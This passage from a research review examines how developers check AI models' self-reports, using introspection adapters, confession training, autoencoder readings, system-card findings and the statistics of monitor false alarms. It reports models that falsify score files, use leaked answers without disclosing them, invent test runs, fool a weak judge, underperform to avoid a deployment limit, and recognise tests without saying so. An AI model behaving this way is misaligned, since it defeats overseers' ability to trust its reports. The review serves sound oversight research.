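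On the hardest quarter of the AuditBench models, the gain was 0.36 points. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that these models are too different from anything in the training set. Merging can only recombine behaviours that someone has already implanted.

### Changes that nobody intended

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour in advance. But a company that fine-tunes a customer-service model on ordinary dialogue may unintentionally weaken its refusals. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied such side effects in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), using 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face.

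They found the right answers by measurement. Each model answered 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and another model scored how far each reply complied with the harmful request, from 1 to 5. If $e_c$ is a model's average score in category $c$, the change to report is

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

where $M_0$ is the original model and $M_i$ the fine-tuned one. If the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, for example, the change is 0.3 and the right report is "slightly riskier", the label for changes from 0.08 up to 0.60.

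Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. At each layer it alters, let $x$ be the input, $h_0$ the output of the original weights and $\Delta h$ what fine-tuning adds. An ordinary introspection adapter adds its own term, computed from $x$ alone:

$$h = h_0 + \Delta h + BAx$$

The difference-aware adapter takes $h_0$ and $\Delta h$ as separate inputs:

$$h = h_0 + B\big[A_0\,\text{norm}(h_0)\,;\;A_\Delta\,\text{norm}(\Delta h)\big]$$

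The semicolon means the two lists are joined end to end. Joining them lets the adapter respond directly to what fine-tuning changed. The adapter was much less accurate when it was given their sum instead.

The team tested the adapters on models from uploaders not in the training set, on four unseen safety categories, and on the two combined. Each figure below averages accuracy and macro-F1, a score that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, over both original models.

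| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest training answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe on the same activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Difference-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

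The new design helps most in the last column, where both models and categories are new and the ordinary adapter barely beats a fixed answer. But the average combines very different results for the two model families, and the evidence that the design generalises to entirely new cases depends on Qwen. For Gemma, the difference-aware adapter named the right direction of change (safer, riskier or unchanged) 51.9% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 51.0% of the time. The adapter's macro-F1 for Gemma was lower than random guessing would give.

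The probe does best on familiar models with new categories, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that classification alone shows no clear practical advantage for trained reports. But a probe can't explain what changed. When the team asked for reports of 200 to 300 words, the difference-aware adapter scored higher than the ordinary one on both model families and all three tests, though both adapters scored lower on new categories.

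To see where the judgment comes from, the researchers paired models that had become safer with models that had become riskier, and copied activations between them while each completed a report on itself. Copying $\Delta h$ alone moved the difference-aware adapter's answer towards the other model's correct judgment. The effect was smaller with the ordinary adapter and sometimes went in the wrong direction. This is some evidence that the difference-aware reports are based on what fine-tuning changed, but the test covered only ten pairs, chosen because both models always reported correctly.

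### Rewarding honest confessions

The methods so far all need someone to know the right answer during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one that doesn't. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a further message requesting a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower that reward.

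Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

The reward model can make mistakes, so it might also reward a dishonest confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect training to favor honest ones. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. A confession that denies the trick might also be rewarded 50% of the time, but one that admits it should be rewarded more often because it is easy to support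 with evidence.

An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

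However, miscounted words are easy to point out. A confession that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the answer itself. The experiment doesn't test a model that can predict which denials the judge would accept, and such a model would have less reason to be honest.

OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but less so about whether models can detect their own mistakes. The medical model may not classify a user's influence on its diagnosis as a mistake. Consistent with this, Barak and colleagues found that a monitor looking for the influence of hints and biases often did worse when it read the confession than when it read the chain of thought.

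Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. On most tests, the trained model was more likely to say that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction. The exception was a test whose prompt warned that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. There, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but the motive is what an evaluator would most want to know. The model with dozens of reward-seeking habits left out the same kind of information.

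Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may confess more accurately because it can draw on the activations behind its own answer. They hope to test this in later work by having the model confess to another model's answers as well and comparing its accuracy on the two.

### Does the training change what the model reports on?

Training a model to explain itself can make the original labels false, so Li suggests collecting new ones during training, either continuously or at intervals, though this takes a lot of resources. Most of the experiments avoid the problem by freezing the model that the reports describe. Li and colleagues concede that the trained explainer is then not explaining itself in the strictest sense, because it describes the model it was before training. Introspection adapters also leave the audited model unchanged, since an evaluator can detach them. In both approaches, the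 model producing the reports differs slightly from the one whose behavior they describe.

The difference-aware adapter increases the gap. Its formula has no separate $\Delta h$ term, so the layers it changes no longer apply the fine-tuning in the usual way. Adding the term back made the reports less accurate. The resulting model is closer to an outside reader of the fine-tuning than to a fine-tuned model reporting on itself.

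In confession training, the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so the model being reported on isn't held fixed. Separate rewards remove the incentive to behave differently but can't guarantee that behaviour stays the same, so OpenAI also trained a control model in the same way but without confessions. Guo and colleagues' penalty on changed answers, described earlier, is another option.

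Another worry is that a model learns what known cases look like and how to talk about them. The invented passwords and medical emergencies show that this happens. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning may give a model a new mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability it already had.

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapters mostly draw out knowledge the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A minimal adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They also examined a copy trained to add a safety warning about protective gear to every sentence. When this copy answered a question about itself, even without an adapter, the logit lens showed related words in its middle layers, but they faded before the output.

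One vector shared by every copy can't contain hundreds of descriptions, so the information must come from the copies. This fits the finding that some models report learned preferences without being trained to. It doesn't show how far to trust a given report, because a vector that makes a model more willing to admit to *something* could produce more invented reports as well as more correct ones.

A stricter control would use matched pairs of models. For the medical model, an evaluator could fine-tune two copies on the same consultations, changing only the diagnoses, so that one copy follows users' suggestions and the other ignores them. The evaluator would train the adapter on many such pairs, hold out one specialty and one fine-tuning method, and count how often only the suggestible copy reports being suggestible. Because both copies would have the same traces of medical fine-tuning, an adapter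 that had only learned to recognise those traces would give the same report for both.

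## How developers check self-reports and reach a verdict

Before releasing a model, a developer can't build a matched copy for every belief or motive the model might leave out of its reports, so the developer has to start from transcripts for which nobody knows what an accurate report would contain. In Anthropic's published audits, researchers use one method to find a possible gap between what a model says and what its activations contain, then try to confirm the gap with another.

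### Suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not voice

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe its activations in text, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

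To see how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had another model judge whether the autoencoder's description of each token showed awareness of being tested. A transcript counted as test-aware if at least one description did. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

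The researchers treated that 4% as an approximate noise floor. It is a rough one, because 2 cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result of 6% on some evaluation could easily be noise. The any-of-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If each description has a probability $\epsilon$ of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors are independent, the probability of wrongly counting a transcript is

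$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^{50}$$

This is 5% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1% and 39% when $\epsilon$ is 1%, so a slightly less reliable autoencoder could make a model look far more suspicious.

The main evidence supporting the measure is that the steering and more realistic prompts described earlier moved it in the expected direction. This doesn't show that the measure captures every suspicion. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model stated, apparently because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand mostly missed the relevant passage. Even tokens right next to the passage gave no sign of it.

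Asking the model afterwards would be simpler, but the model can then reread the conversation and notice clues it missed while acting. This method also depends on the model answering honestly. Anthropic's alignment researchers add that it is unclear how well calibrated models are at judging whether a transcript is realistic.

### Switching the suspicion off

Anthropic also used the Jacobian lens on a version of the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and it showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read the emails about the affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words.

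If Sonnet 4.5 had said it behaved well because blackmail is wrong, the intervention would show that this explanation was incomplete. A list of words from the lens could not show that by itself. But "fictional" also appears in the lens when Claude plays a character other than itself, so removing it may affect more than a belief about being tested.

In another case, from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the numbers look plausible. The transcript already proves the falsification, so the lens adds evidence only about the motive, and that evidence is weaker. "Manipulation" is also an ordinary word for changing data, so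 an auditor would want to know how often it appears during honest edits.

When developers plant a goal in a model, they know its motive. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed the words "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" in a model whose training had led it to sabotage code, but no such words in an unmodified model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models.

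Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit a similar reward-exploiting model. The agent could find the root cause without seeing the training data, but only with an autoencoder that read a layer just before the model's midpoint. The output of autoencoders that read a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of exploiting a reward model. The autoencoder the researchers evaluated on Opus 4.6 also read a layer at that depth, so it may miss motives of this kind.

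### What recent system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, covers self-reports in several ways. In one test, which is much like planting a hint, the researchers gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, then checked whether its final message disclosed the source. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time.

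The card also describes a search for gaps between the model's words and its internal state. An investigator built on Claude reads a transcript and uses an autoencoder on the activations. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. Several of these bear directly on self-reports:

- The model leaves out a caveat that it internally treats as important.
- It reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readings suggest that it had already decided to.
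- It describes an action as routine while representing it as against the rules. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, the previous version, has a similar finding.
- It answers a question about its inner life while representing the answer as a scripted performance.

In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs" the second version won decisively. It had no way to run code in that session, so the transcript alone is enough to show that the report was false. According to the autoencoder's output, the model also knew it was "inventing a narrative". That is plausible, but the output could also reflect the surrounding text, which shows that no run took place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case in which Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros, used one and set a variable called No_macro_used to True. Anyone can check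 that false statement against the script, and only the claim that the model meant to mislead a grader depends on the autoencoder.

The finding about scripted answers also matters for the card's interviews, in which Anthropic asks the model about its circumstances. The model's ratings of its own sentiment were highly consistent between interviews, but memorised answers would be consistent too. The model itself often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. But a rehearsed answer can still be true, so the autoencoder's reading doesn't show that the ratings are false.

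Anthropic concludes that none of these patterns indicates significant misalignment. It doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the search. The results can't show how common the gaps are, because the researchers searched only transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the findings may not hold for the version Anthropic released.

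Anthropic's next card, for Mythos 5.2, does give rates for test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and that a score of at least 6 means the internal readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card offers almost no estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour. The objection is fair, because the judge is inferring that the suspicion caused the choice, and autoencoder readings did not improve such inferences in the CHIVE tests. Anthropic could measure the effect directly by switching the suspicion off, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

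OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon include results on how much misbehaviour the models' visible reasoning reveals. Those results don't show whether the reasoning matches the models' internal computation.

Outside assessors can examine some of this evidence. Anthropic lets them test versions of a model with and without its training against harmful requests. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outsiders now need access to a model's internals, including the ability to steer it, because models can recognise a test without writing that they have. Assessors cannot always publish everything they see. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor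 of about 1.9. METR based this partly on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers of such a report cannot check much of the evidence behind its conclusion.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a developer has a check for the medical model's claim that it considered only the symptoms. In testing, the check catches 60% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a share $p$ of all reports are false, the probability that a flagged report is false is

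$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.6\,p}{0.6\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

The table shows what happens with 10,000 reports. In the last column, a move to long consultations doubles the rate of wrong flags.

| | Half of reports false | 2% false | 2% false, wrong flags doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 3,000 | 120 | 120 |
| True reports flagged | 250 | 490 | 980 |
| Flags that are right | 92% | 20% | 11% |
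| Unflagged reports that are false | 30% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The check is equally good in the first two columns, which differ only in the share of reports that are false. Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of true and false reports, so a developer who saw 92% of flags confirmed in testing could find that four in five are wrong in ordinary use, where false reports may be much rarer. Searches of transcripts that monitoring has already flagged can mislead in the same way, since real problems are probably more common there than elsewhere.

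The 5% false-alarm rate is an estimate. If it came from 5 wrong flags on 100 true reports, the real rate could be between about 1.6% and 11%. With 2% of reports false, between 10% and 43% of flags could be correct. With 50 wrong flags on 1,000 true reports, the range for the false-alarm rate is 3.7% to 6.5%, narrow enough to detect a doubling in a new context. But the developer has to collect those true reports from the new context.

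A check whose flags are mostly wrong can still help a developer decide which cases to examine. In the middle column, the developer could run the deletion test on all 610 flagged consultations. At 30 replies with the suggestion and 30 without, that takes 36,600 replies, compared with 600,000 for testing every consultation. This would not find the 80 false reports that the check missed. To estimate roughly how many there are, the developer could also test a random 500 of the unflagged consultations, which should turn up about four.

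### Checks that fail together

A second check helps less the more its errors overlap with the first one's. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports are false, the second check has the same error rates as the first, and the developer acts only when both flag a report. If their errors are independent, both checks flag 72 false reports and about 25 true ones, so 75% of joint flags are right. If the second check instead wrongly flags half of the true reports that the first wrongly flagged, the joint flags include 245 true reports and only 23% are right. That is hardly better than the 20% for a single check, and the developer misses 128 of the 200 false reports instead of 80.

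Several natural pairings have this problem:

| Checks | What could mislead both |
|---|---|
| Two probes trained on the same labels | A feature that accompanied the concept in those labelled cases |
| A probe, and steering along the probe's direction | A direction that represents something other than the concept |
| An autoencoder and an activation oracle | Guessing from nearby text, or reading a layer without the relevant information |
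| An autoencoder and a judge who reads the transcript | Text that makes a false explanation look plausible |
| The chain of thought and a later explanation | A habit of giving the same learned account in both |
| An AI investigator and an AI grader from one model family | Shared blind spots, or leniency towards their own kind |

Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when Anthropic told it that Claude had produced them than when Anthropic named another company's model. An investigator and a grader from the same model family could also overlook the same things, and this test would not detect that.

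The deletion test and a probe make a better pair, because the test depends on the model's answers and the probe on its activations. A training method that plants a known habit adds a third kind of evidence, if that habit resembles the one in question. The trace in the rigged arithmetic tool case was useful for a similar reason, because a detail the autoencoder had invented was unlikely to also appear in the trace.

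If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the deletion test, the probe and the trace may all be accurate about behaviour that won't occur in ordinary use.

### When to withhold judgement

According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, test awareness kept Apollo Research from reaching a verdict on Opus 4.6. Apollo saw so much of it in early versions that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Test awareness was also METR's main concern about Anthropic's assessment of the model. Apollo's response seems right, because more transcripts from a test that the model recognises would only have measured more precisely how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

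Developers also can't reach a verdict on a self-report just because an instrument detects nothing. A reading isn't enough either if nobody has tested the instrument on labelled cases from the disputed context.

Suppose the probe indicates that the user's suggestion influenced the medical model's diagnosis in a long consultation, but the model denies it. If the model diagnoses sinusitis in 27 of 30 replies with the suggestion and 6 of 30 without it, the denial is false. If the counts are 27 and 26, the evidence favours the denial, and the evaluator should check whether the probe also fails in other long consultations. If they are 18 and 14, the difference could easily be chance. The evaluator can collect more replies, but until then should record the case as undecided rather than use the probe to decide it.

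A verdict can also settle one part of a report and leave another open. In the case of the rigged arithmetic tool, the transcript proved that Opus 4.6 left out the tool's conflicting result, and the trace showed that it drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own. This left open whether the model meant to deceive. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to hide it. Recording only "false report, deception detected" would have overstated the evidence.

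### What a claim of verification should state

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For a claim that someone has verified a model's self-reports, readers need at least the following:

- The report tested. This means the question and the model's answer, and whether the claim concerns a cause, a current state or a learned habit. "The model reports its reasoning accurately" is too broad to test.
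- The internal measure. The developer should name the instrument, the layer and the tokens, state whether it chose them before seeing the results, and describe any intervention that confirmed the reading. If the check used behaviour alone, the claim should make that clear.
- The contexts tried, including those where the check failed. Readers also need to know how the developer selected the transcripts and whether the model showed signs of recognising a test.
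- The false-alarm rate, with the number of true reports behind it and the share of false reports caught. An estimate of how common false reports are in ordinary use lets readers work out what a flag is worth.
- The model version, down to the snapshot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model, so a result for one may apply to the other. The reverse can happen within a single conversation. When safeguards block Fable 5.1 on certain topics, an older Claude model can take over, and a user who then asks about an earlier answer may get an explanation from a model that didn't write it.
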